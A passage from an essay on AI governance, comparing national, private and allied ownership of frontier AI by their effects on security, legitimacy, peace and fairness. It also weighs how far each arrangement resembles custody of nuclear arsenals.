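A government that centralises frontier AI also signals its intentions to other governments. Belfield argues that a rival that expected to lose the race could accept American domination, seek an agreement or threaten to use force. Threats could escalate from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The rival would especially fear a surprise attack, because one leader could secretly decide to use the new system against it.

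Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project comes first on security but last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. Private companies come first on feasibility, since they already exist, but last on legitimacy, security and safety. The allied partnership comes second on security, last on feasibility and first on the other five qualities. These rankings are one researcher's judgment and do not measure how large the gaps are. A small loss of security might matter more than a large gain in legitimacy if it let someone steal a model's weights.

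The ranking for peace is probably the weakest. A president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if Japan, Britain and several companies had to know about it, and the partners could show a rival parts of their risk assessments. But the partnership is supposed to have a clear lead over China and would control nearly all the best chips, so Beijing might see it less as a restraint on Washington than as a single project uniting all of China's rivals.

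Bostrom proposes to reduce the alarm by selling rivals shares in AI companies. Chinese investors who stood to profit from an American company would have a reason not to sabotage it. He does not claim that this would make China give up its own models. A country that fears for its security wants to use the technology as well as profit from it, and the events of June suggest that owning shares would not guarantee access. If a Chinese fund had owned a fifth of Anthropic then, it would have had a fifth of the profits, but the export order would have kept it from using Fable.

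A state AI project could also endanger the state's own citizens. The Manhattan Project hid its budget from the cabinet and almost all of Congress, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. The atomic bomb couldn't help Roosevelt govern, but Bostrom notes that AGI could take over much of the work of intelligence analysts, propagandists, police and soldiers. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs many such people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If one state project held the only system that could replace them, whoever controlled it would depend less on other people's consent.

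Private ownership does not remove this danger, since a chief executive might be tempted too. But under Bostrom's model, the company and the government could each block the other. Ackerman might answer that a company already working closely with the security agencies is not much of a check. This is a fair objection to a company that accepts every government request, but it is weaker against Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon.

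Bostrom also raises the question of fairness, since an American state project would shut out the roughly 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He compares state and private ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project, the worldwide figure would still be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of company shares today. By this measure both arrangements are extremely unequal, and many people outside America own no shares at all. Within the United States, nationalisation would be more equal than private ownership, provided that voters really controlled the project.

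### Which arrangements come closest to a nuclear arsenal

A government department that owned the models, guarded the weights and decided on their use would come closest to nuclear custody, because one state would hold every part of custody and answer for the results. The centralised project would come nearly as close, because the nuclear programme also relied on contractors. The allied partnership resembles NATO's arrangements for the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe, which allied aircraft may carry but only the American president can authorise for use.

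Soft nationalisation would let a government stop a model and make a growing share of the decisions about its use, without ownership. Bostrom's proposal would move AI furthest from the way governments hold nuclear arsenals. A 5 per cent government shareholding would bring AI hardly any closer to that arrangement, because it would give the government a little ownership but no custody.

Even if the US government took over every American frontier AI company, custody of AI would still differ greatly from custody of nuclear arsenals. China's open-weight models would still be on computers all over the world. The government would also have to decide whether to keep serving the public. If it did, it would be running a business with customers around the world, which holding a nuclear arsenal doesn't involve. If it stopped, hospitals and companies would lose tools they use every day, and many would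 turn to Chinese models.

A government takeover would make some promises to other countries easier to keep. The government could order its own staff to stop training, and it could supply a model to Kenyan hospitals without bargaining over the price. But other states would also have to accept its claim to stewardship, and they would have new reasons not to, because the government would be stronger and the companies could no longer refuse its orders. The five nuclear powers owned their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but their recognised status came from that treaty, in which they accepted duties.

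Ownership by itself would therefore mostly increase a state's power. It would support a claim to stewardship only if the state also gave up some of its new freedom, for example by admitting foreign inspectors or by letting other countries hold some of the signatures needed to start a training run. The allied partnership could do this for its members, who might then see the United States as a steward, though China would have little reason to agree. Under soft nationalisation, a government could offer the same inspections and signatures by writing them into private companies' licences. If the United States had owned Anthropic in June 2026 and made no such commitments, Britain would still have had to ask Washington for an exemption, which Washington could have refused.
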